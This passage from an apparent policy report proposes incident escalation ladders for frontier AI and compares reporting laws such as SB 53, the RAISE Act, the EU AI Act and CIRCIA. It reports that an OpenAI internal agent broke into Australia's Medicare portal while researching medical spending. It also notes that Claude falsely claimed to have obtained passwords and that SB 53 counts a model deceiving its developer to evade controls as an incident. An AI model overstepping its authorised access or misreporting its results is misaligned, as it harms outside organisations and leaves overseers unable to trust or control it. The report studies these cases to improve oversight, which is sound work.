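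But secrecy can also hide poor work, because if only the developer and one agency know about a failure, both may prefer to keep it quiet. A small group of independent biologists with security clearance could review the full record of serious cases and report publicly whether the parties followed the ladder. The case for secrecy is also much weaker at level 4, because doctors who don't know which disease to look for will miss cases. At that level, health agencies should name the pathogen quickly, even if the police would prefer to wait.

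### When someone may have released a pathogen

The last level depends on public health systems that have little to do with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes US biosecurity governance as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. There are also gaps before a release. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border officers can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. An officer who finds an unlabelled vial may not know whether it is a level 3 incident or a problem with the paperwork.

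*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that a biological attack becomes less attractive if the target country can detect it, identify the attacker and recover quickly. According to the paper, AI, cheaper DNA and laboratory automation are giving new actors capabilities that only state programmes once had. It proposes preventive rules for AI models, biological data, DNA synthesis and laboratories, along with permanent monitoring for outbreaks, better ways of tracing an attack to its source, and stronger medical supply chains.

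These investments would probably be more likely to deter a government, which has something to lose, than someone who wants to kill people at any cost. But they would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worthwhile even if they deter nobody. Gronvall likewise wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, alongside screening.

Developers can help trace an attack. If police suspect someone of releasing a biological agent, the person's conversations with a model may reveal what they were trying to make, which could save doctors days of testing. The developer should send that information to the health agency and the police at the same time.

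Police and doctors may disagree about what to do next, because police want to keep samples as evidence and avoid alerting a suspect, while doctors want to share samples and warn anyone who may have been near the release. The ladder puts police in charge at level 3 and the health agency at level 4, because once people may be infected, finding and treating them is more urgent than building a prosecution.

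## Connecting the ladder to incident-reporting duties

No step on either ladder begins until someone who has noticed a problem reports it outside their organisation. Several laws already require developers or victims to report incidents, but most of these duties begin only after serious harm, and the laws require little of whoever receives the report. A ladder therefore has to specify who receives a report, who sets the escalation level and who acts next.

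### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

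| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
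| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public hears of it | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took nine days to tell its own senior officials. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay, because the first was a failure of monitoring and the third happened inside the government.

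The email was fairly good. OpenAI explained how the model had got the server to carry out its instructions and what the model had read. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and offered a briefing. But the email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, so it probably looked like an ordinary bug report.

According to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure was too slow. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. It also reports that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. The known harm was small. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026)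 quotes Albanese as saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage". If the agent had taken patient records, the same delays would have left people exposed for three months.

### From a report to a level

Each country needs one duty desk to receive reports of AI incidents, with staff at all hours and a phone number that every frontier developer has tested. For biological cases, the desk would bring in the police contact and the public health biologist. It should acknowledge a report within, say, 30 minutes. If it doesn't, the developer calls the next person on an agreed list. Had this deadline applied in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have known within the hour that nobody had read its email.

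The developer proposes a level for the incident because it has the evidence, and the duty officer confirms or changes it. The proposed level applies until the officer decides, so the developer can suspend an account without waiting for permission.

Each level already has a list of actions and the agencies responsible for them. The desk passes the report to those agencies and records the name of the person who has accepted each task. If nobody accepts a task within the time limit, the desk calls the head of the responsible agency.

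The first report should contain only what a developer can know before anyone has found the cause. OpenAI could probably have completed one like this on 12 August:

| Item | Possible answer in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| Proposed level | 3, because the agent got into a real organisation |
| When it happened, and when the developer noticed | 19 June; 12 August |
| Who may be affected, and whether they know | Services Australia; no |
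| What the model or user did | Ran instructions on a server, read program files and settings |
| Whether it is continuing | No sign of continuing access |
| What the developer has done | Reviewed the records of the run |
| What nobody knows yet | Whether anyone else has used the same weakness |
| Someone who can answer questions now | A named engineer and a phone number |

California requires less information, but some of it is harder to provide. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same items for New York. A developer has to do at least some legal analysis before it can explain why an incident qualifies. Neither list includes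 who is in danger or whether the incident is still going on, which a duty officer would want to know first.

CISA has moved in a more useful direction. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the form that the agency introduced on 9 November for victims of cyberattacks. Victims now describe what they saw using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA expects this to help it connect attacks that would otherwise look separate. If developers used the same terms, the agency could match a developer's report about a user with a hospital's report about an intrusion.

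### What the laws require

Only California's entries below come directly from a statute. A company should check the others, particularly those for Illinois, against the legal text before relying on them.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident", usually involving death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force |
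| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably similar | 72 hours | State authorities | Unconfirmed | Not in force until early 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
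| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Same as the Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | None of its own | Voluntary; signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Subpoena, then possible court action | Not in force; final rule apparently still under White House review |

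**California.** SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
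4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an incident that already meets one of these definitions. If a developer discovers that a user is about to attack a hospital, but nobody has been hurt yet, SB 53 probably doesn't require a report.

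The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out many attacks that people direct. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a similar campaign might fall outside the definition even if it did enormous damage. The Medicare breach almost certainly fell outside SB 53 too, because nobody died or was injured.

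Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Office of Emergency Services must review each report. The law allows it to share reports with the federal government or other state agencies, but doesn't require it to do so or to warn victims. The office's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and should give outsiders some idea of how often developers report.

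New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the shorter deadline may not produce many more reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the fine. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the state attorney general enforces the law and private parties can't sue under it.

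Official descriptions differ on when the 72 hours begin. The governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), starts the clock at the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* refers to any time developers "reasonably believe" one has occurred. If a developer has good evidence on a Monday and its lawyers reach a determination two weeks later, the first reading allows 17 days from that Monday and the second allows three. The second is closer to the starting point a ladder should use, judging by WHO's experience.

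The EU AI Act requires reporting "without undue delay", and only the code of practice sets deadlines in days. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period generally starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which gives developers an incentive to investigate less thoroughly.

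The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, puts the reporting duty on the victim, not on the developer whose model an attacker used. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes the trigger as "substantial cyber incidents". The law needs a detailed rule before it takes effect, which CISA proposed in April 2024. CISA missed a legal deadline to finish the rule in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, Mascellino reported, and until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

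*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the 72-hour reporting period will start from a "reasonable belief" that a reportable incident has occurred. The final text wasn't public in October, and companies were still arguing about who must report, what triggers a report and how to avoid sending the same information to several agencies.

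### One attack under every law

Suppose that criminals attack two hospitals in March 2027, when CIRCIA's rule is in force and covers large hospitals.

- **Monday 1 March, 10 a.m.:** a reviewer at a Californian developer sees that a user is having its model probe a hospital in Albany, New York. The developer suspends the account, but the criminals continue with a different company's model.
- **Wednesday 3 March, 8 a.m.:** the Albany hospital and another in Ghent, Belgium, lose their patient records. Both suspect an attack at once. Neither knows that AI was involved.
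- **Friday 5 March:** a patient in Ghent dies after an ambulance has to go to a more distant hospital.
- **Monday 8 March:** the Albany hospital pays a ransom. The developer compares its records with the news and realises that its model helped with both attacks.

The last column covers the same case, except that the criminals ran a stolen copy of the model from the start, and the developer learned this on 8 March.

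| Authority | Who reports to it | Latest date for the report | If the criminals used a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium's cyber agency, under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law | Ghent hospital | 4 March | 4 March |
| CISA, under CIRCIA | Albany hospital | 6 March, then 9 March for the ransom | Same |
| EU AI Office, under the code | Developer | 10 March if the disruption is irreversible, otherwise 18 March | 10 or 13 March |
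| New York | Developer | Never | 11 March |
| Illinois | Developer | Probably never | Probably 11 March |
| California | Developer | Never | 23 March, or 9 March to the police or a similar authority if more deaths are imminent |

The Belgian agency learns of the incident first, from a hospital that can't tell it about the model. The AI Office is the first authority to learn about the model, at least a week after the developer saw someone probing the Albany hospital. California, where the developer is based, may never learn of it, because one death is far below the threshold of 50, nobody stole the weights and people directed the attack. If the criminals had stolen the weights, the same death would trigger reporting duties in all three states.

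Even if everyone met every deadline, the evidence would still be in separate places. CISA would have the hospital's account of the intrusion, and the AI Office would have the developer's account of the user. None of these laws clearly requires CISA and the AI Office to compare the accounts.

Under the cyber ladder, the incident would have reached level 2 at 10 a.m. on 1 March. The developer would have had until 2 p.m. to warn the Albany hospital and call the agency, almost two days before the hospital lost its records. The warning might not have stopped the attack, but the hospital could have checked its records for an intrusion and disconnected its backups. If the attacker had used a stolen copy of the model, the developer would have seen nothing on 1 March, and the ladder would have started with the hospitals.

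### Letting one report count for several laws

During a real attack, a developer might have to report to three states, the EU and a federal agency while its security team is still trying to stop the attacker. A ladder that required another report would add to that work.

SB 53 contains a possible solution, which is to let the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The document can qualify even if it doesn't require reports to California. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office will also be able to approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative.

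If the federal government published a ladder with a 24-hour deadline and both states accepted it, one call to the duty desk could start a process that satisfied all three governments. This arrangement would also make voluntary federal guidance partly binding, because a developer that opts in and then misses the federal standard violates California's law. The ladder would have to cover everything in California's definition, including a model that deceives its developer. Developers would still have to report separately to the EU, though a common form would reduce the work.

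A warning at level 1 should remain separate from all this and never start a legal deadline.

### The October 2026 practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October cover incidents at a much earlier stage than the reporting laws do. They define an "SI control incident" as an uninstructed breach of the operator's controls, even if it affects no one outside the company. The Medicare breach clearly meets this definition, because OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending and the agent broke into a server.

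The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, an agent might find a working password for an outside system and try to log in, but a network filter blocks the attempt.

The definition also covers incidents outside computer security, such as an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission. It excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions and criminals who use a model as a tool, as in the hospital example, because in both cases somebody gave the instructions. State laws wouldn't cover many of those cases either, so the ladders' lower levels would have to cover them.

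gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the ten practices. The last three are about reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Affected parties come first on the list, which is a sensible order because they can close the hole. Earlier practices also recommend that developers create channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them. Services Australia had such a channel for the public, and its experience shows that somebody also has to watch it.

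The agencies tell each company to set clear criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and note that some of the practices may apply only at certain severities. But they list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work, so for now each company has to invent its own scale. A 2 on one developer's scale might be as severe as a 4 on another's, and an official receiving both reports couldn't tell from the scores which was more urgent. Developers could use the ladder's levels as their scores until the agencies publish a common scale.

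The publication from NIST's May workshop on AI incidents lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. If a bank builds an agent on a developer's model and the agent breaks into another company, the bank and the developer could each reasonably think that the other should report it. Until this is officially settled, whoever notices first should call the duty desk, since a duplicate report does much less harm than a missing one.

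### A 24-hour rule for broken safety claims

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a trigger that doesn't depend on harm. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident.

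For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. If a web designer uses the model to do this on a practice network a month after release, the developer has a day to report it because the claim now looks wrong, even though nobody has been harmed.

The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate with extensive access to the system and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. Ortega takes these powers from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the proposal, gives the example of someone using a model to help make a bioweapon. The agency would bring together specialists in AI security, bioweapons and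 pandemics.

The rule's main advantage is that the developer's own published or filed claim sets the standard in advance, so the developer can't easily decide after an embarrassing event that it didn't count. The rule would also have covered most of the cases that SB 53 misses.

One problem is that a developer that makes modest claims will have less to report, so an agency would have to review the claims before release and reject vague ones. Another is that "weakens" has no minimum. Almost every new jailbreak weakens some claim slightly, and the trick that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 would have qualified even though other models could do the same things. On a ladder, an event that only weakens a claim could start at level 1, and one that refutes it could go to level 2.

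The proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's internal agent in the Medicare breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. They should do so after the incidents of 2026, because an agent under test may have fewer safeguards than a public one and can still reach the internet.

### Too many reports, too soon

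Rules like these face the Frontier Model Forum's objections that broad duties bury serious reports, hasty deadlines make reports unreliable, and vague definitions lead companies to report different things. The Forum wants companies to help write precise definitions. Critical infrastructure operators have made similar complaints about CIRCIA, and many of their comments asked for a narrower scope and less work.

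Some of the evidence supports them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach among billions of runs, and a rule that made developers report every odd result would be useless. Early reports can also be wrong. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A developer that relied on those claims in the first hour could have wrongly told a company that it had lost control of its network.

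But the developer is often the only one who can see the early signs. Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion into its server in the 12 weeks before OpenAI's email. OpenAI knew about it for at least four of those weeks. The Forum's voluntary agreement wouldn't have helped, because the Forum's members share information with one another and Services Australia isn't a member. If companies alone decide which signs are worth reporting, nobody outside those companies can tell whether they decide well.

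The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of report. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. Warning a victim requires a few facts within hours, while learning how to prevent the next incident requires a careful explanation that can wait for weeks. The EU's NIS2 law separates the two by having an essential service, such as a large hospital, send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice with a first assessment within 72 hours, and usually a final report a month after that. A developer could do the same, leaving the cause blank in the early warning.

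The burden on officials depends mostly on what they have to do with each report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers send a total of 200 early notices a week. If an official needs 10 minutes to read each one and decide whether it is urgent, the work takes about 33 hours, or one person's working week. Investigating every notice for 20 hours would take 4,000 hours, or 100 people working full time. The duty desk should therefore read every notice quickly and investigate only those that reach level 2.

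The Forum is right that the definitions need to be precise, but a precise definition can also be broad. For example, an engineer can check in minutes whether "the model acted against a named organisation that had not agreed to a test", and this trigger is much broader than California's definition. The law could make early reporting safer for companies by protecting developers from penalties when an honest early report turns out to be wrong, and reserving penalties for late reports.

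Near misses are the hardest part of this dispute to settle. Mandatory immediate reports would probably produce the noise that the Forum fears, but voluntary sharing lets companies withhold the most embarrassing cases. Developers could send the agency a confidential monthly list, with a line or two on each near miss, and call the desk immediately only if other organisations might have the same weakness. Large developers in California must already send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, by default every three months, so a short monthly list would not add much work.

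## Who agrees the ladder and what binds them

A ladder gives companies and agencies duties that they may not want to carry out when an incident happens. Several kinds of agreement could hold them to those duties, from a public promise to a law. The examples in the table are real, but none was written as an escalation ladder.

| Form | Example | Who signs | Who can declare a level | Who can compel action | What a breach costs |
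|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | White House Accord | Six companies and the president | Nobody | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Agreement among companies | Frontier Model Forum, March 2025 | The Forum's members | Nobody | Nobody outside the group | Other members' trust |
| Agreement with a testing agency | CAISI's testing agreements | The agency and one developer | Nobody yet, though an agreement could name someone | Nobody yet | Probably the end of the cooperation |
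| Code backed by law | EU code of practice | Developers that choose to | Nobody | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Fines under the Act |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | Nobody needs to | Nobody | The state attorney general, through the courts | Up to $1 million per violation |

None of these arrangements gives anyone the authority to declare a level that obliges others to act, which a reliability coordinator has on the power grid.

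### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four commitments. The companies added dates on 3 December, when the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Commitment | What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
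|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan for technical controls, then have minimum standards in place | 31 December 2026 for the plan, 31 January 2027 for the standards |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
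| An independent outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees all this | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines are less strict than they appear. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the word "aim" comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the companies had already adopted several of the practices.

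Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. If an agent repeated the Medicare breach in February 2027, OpenAI could meet every deadline and still have no duty under the accord to tell the Australian government. Microsoft and Amazon aren't signatories, although both host other companies' models and would have to apply restrictions under the cyber ladder.

The accord could still be a useful starting point. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on common levels. Their new auditors could also check whether each company has tested its emergency contacts and met its deadlines for warning victims. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as the companies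 "accepting responsibility".

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's six members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as an attempt to misuse a model; and capabilities of concern. The agreement covers risks to public safety and national security, mainly from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

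The purpose of the exchange also limits how members can safely use it. A developer can use a warning to block an attacker or fix a filter. Using the same channel to learn about a rival's prices, customers or launch dates would be risky, because competition authorities might treat that as collusion.

This agreement suits the lowest level of a ladder better than the accord does, because engineers can warn each other without involving a chief executive or a regulator. But a member that keeps an embarrassing incident to itself faces no fine, and the others may never find out. xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members.

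### Testing agreements with CAISI

A testing agency is a good partner for an escalation ladder because it may already know the model involved in an incident. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later turned the institute into CAISI, which had become CAISSI by October 2026. No public information suggests that these agreements let the agency delay a release or order a suspension.

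A White House framework from summer 2026 is also voluntary. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The framework has rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and protects the companies' intellectual property. Officials reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

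CAISI and a developer could add incident terms to an agreement like this. The terms would name a contact on each side, set deadlines for sharing evidence, and specify who can raise the level and how long a restriction can last. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts only about five frontier labs, so agreeing terms with each would be much quicker than passing a law.

The government could help enforce the terms by buying AI only from developers that accept them. A developer that ignored a level 3 call could then lose federal contracts. That threat is weak if the company earns little from the government, or if an agency depends on the company's model and can't easily replace it.

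### Codes and statutes

The EU has the strongest powers in force. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse.

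The Act also has something close to an independent trigger. A panel of outside scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects a model poses a specific risk across the EU. But an alert only leads officials to look into the suspected risk. The formal steps before an order would probably take far longer than the two hours the illustrative cyber ladder allows for restricting a model.

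The US government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 to stop a model. Those controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a clumsy way to deal with an American criminal or a dangerous jailbreak.

Only Congress could give an agency a power designed for this purpose that covers every developer. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports that members of the next Congress want to regulate AI, but that any bill must survive a veto from President Trump, who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a strict law seems unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his position.

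A badly timed federal law could leave a gap. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes that Congress copy the main parts of the state AI laws and override the originals. Khan warns that Congress could override the state rules years before the federal tests and auditors exist. Incident reporting could have the same gap if Congress cancelled the state deadlines before a national duty desk opened.

### Antitrust, liability and privacy

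Companies have reasonable legal worries about joining a ladder, although they sometimes exaggerate them.

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Sharing warnings is fairly safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. A promise by several developers to suspend the same feature together is riskier, because a customer could call it an agreement to restrict supply.

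The labs asked Congress to deal with this. Saunders (*AIPolitics 29*, 2026) found in September that Congress already had a suitable antitrust bill, but House leaders had scheduled a vote on electricity costs instead. That weekend, Sacks replied to Amodei that Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. That is true of one company acting alone, but it doesn't settle what several companies may agree to do together.

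The parties could reduce the risk by having each developer sign with the agency and not with its rivals. The agency would declare a level, and each developer would carry out its own duties without discussing them with the others. A short exemption from Congress would reduce the risk further.

If a developer misses a deadline, a victim's lawyer can use that as evidence against it, and if it suspends a service by mistake, customers may bring claims. Legislators could protect developers from liability for issuing warnings or suspending services in good faith, but not for harm that their models cause. Customer contracts should also allow emergency suspensions.

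**Privacy.** US law generally stops communications providers from volunteering customers' messages or identities to the government, unless the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If courts apply these rules to chatbots, a developer could report an explicit threat but might not be allowed to give police a name at level 2 of the biological ladder, when the danger is less clear. The law also allows disclosure with the user's consent, which developers could ask for in their terms of service, but changing the law would be more reliable.

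The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks when companies share information about cyberattacks. It protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims if they follow its rules for sharing signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The act also limits how regulators can use what they receive.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November, and a later extension ran only until 30 September 2026. Its status since then is uncertain, so a company should confirm that the act is in force before relying on it. Even when in force, it doesn't cover a developer that warns a rival about a banned user's interest in smallpox, because that isn't a cyber threat. Congress could fix both problems with a permanent law that covers biological warnings.

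### Secrets and the proposed fusion center

Governments sometimes know who is trying to get hold of a dangerous capability but can't tell the developer, because the information is classified. Khan points out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed for AI testing don't exist in a usable form, and that building them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

Hersman's proposed AI threat fusion center is meant to close this gap. The case for it is strongest in biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already have ways to share at least unclassified information about them. Biological cases are rare, the evidence is more sensitive, and Hersman finds no established mechanism for sharing it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a similar federal "fusion point".

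A centre like this would be most useful at level 2 of the biological ladder. Suppose a developer sees a skilled user hiding their identity, and an intelligence agency knows that the user's employer has a weapons programme. Neither fact is enough alone, but a few cleared employees at each developer could combine them, and the centre could send everyone else a short unclassified instruction, such as to treat the account as level 2.

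The main doubt is whether the US government can build it. The planned AI-ISAC, which would handle less sensitive material, apparently still hasn't opened. Adding a few biologists and company liaisons to an existing intelligence centre may be easier.

### Who decides when the parties disagree

Under the illustrative cyber ladder, a developer could end a justified restriction after one day by refusing to renew it. The main political dispute about AI safety in Washington is whether the government should be able to overrule the developer.

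The Trump administration would mostly leave these decisions to companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that making AI safe is the companies' responsibility.

There is a decent case for this. Developers understand their models better than officials do and can act within minutes. The government's one big intervention, the June suspension, went badly. Hersman says officials administered the controls in a "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" way.

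But a company that suspends its service bears the losses itself, while other people suffer most of the harm if it waits. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the company failed to act even though it had the knowledge it needed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want a federal role, but they disagree about how strong it should be. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to test frontier models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

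Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the overall pace of development. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

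Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that a company shapes regulation to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had explained the worry more fully in October, when a bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

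This is a good objection to a fixed computing threshold. Computing gets cheaper, so a start-up may soon cross a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today, and a big company can more easily afford compliance staff. The objection is weaker against government authority itself, because Anthropic would be one of the first companies a regulator could stop and has already lost 18 days of service to a government order. Congress could answer much of the complaint by limiting the power to developers above a certain revenue, as California does with its penalties, and by asking people outside the leading labs to write the tests.

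Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little support for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. Some critics think it is too weak. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate.

The ladder requires a narrower and faster power than the power to block training, which applies before a model exists and could give officials weeks to make each decision. Congress could let the agency extend a one-day restriction to, say, 14 days if it gives the developer written evidence and a judge approves within 48 hours. The restriction would then expire unless the agency made its case again. In June, Anthropic could have used this process to show, perhaps within two days, that weaker models could do the same things.

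### Does committing in advance work?

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that frontier developers plan for preventing disasters but not for acting together when prevention fails. To fix this, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger it, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

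The reasoning is that people hold back when they don't know what others will do. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know exactly how much was needed, even though it would have left them all better off.

An example with invented numbers shows when filing plans would help. Attackers are using models from two developers and can carry on unless both restrict access. Restricting access costs a developer $20 million. If both do it, each avoids $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, for a net gain of $30 million. A developer that restricts access alone loses $20 million.

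If *q* is the probability that the other developer restricts, restricting is worthwhile when

50*q* − 20 > 0

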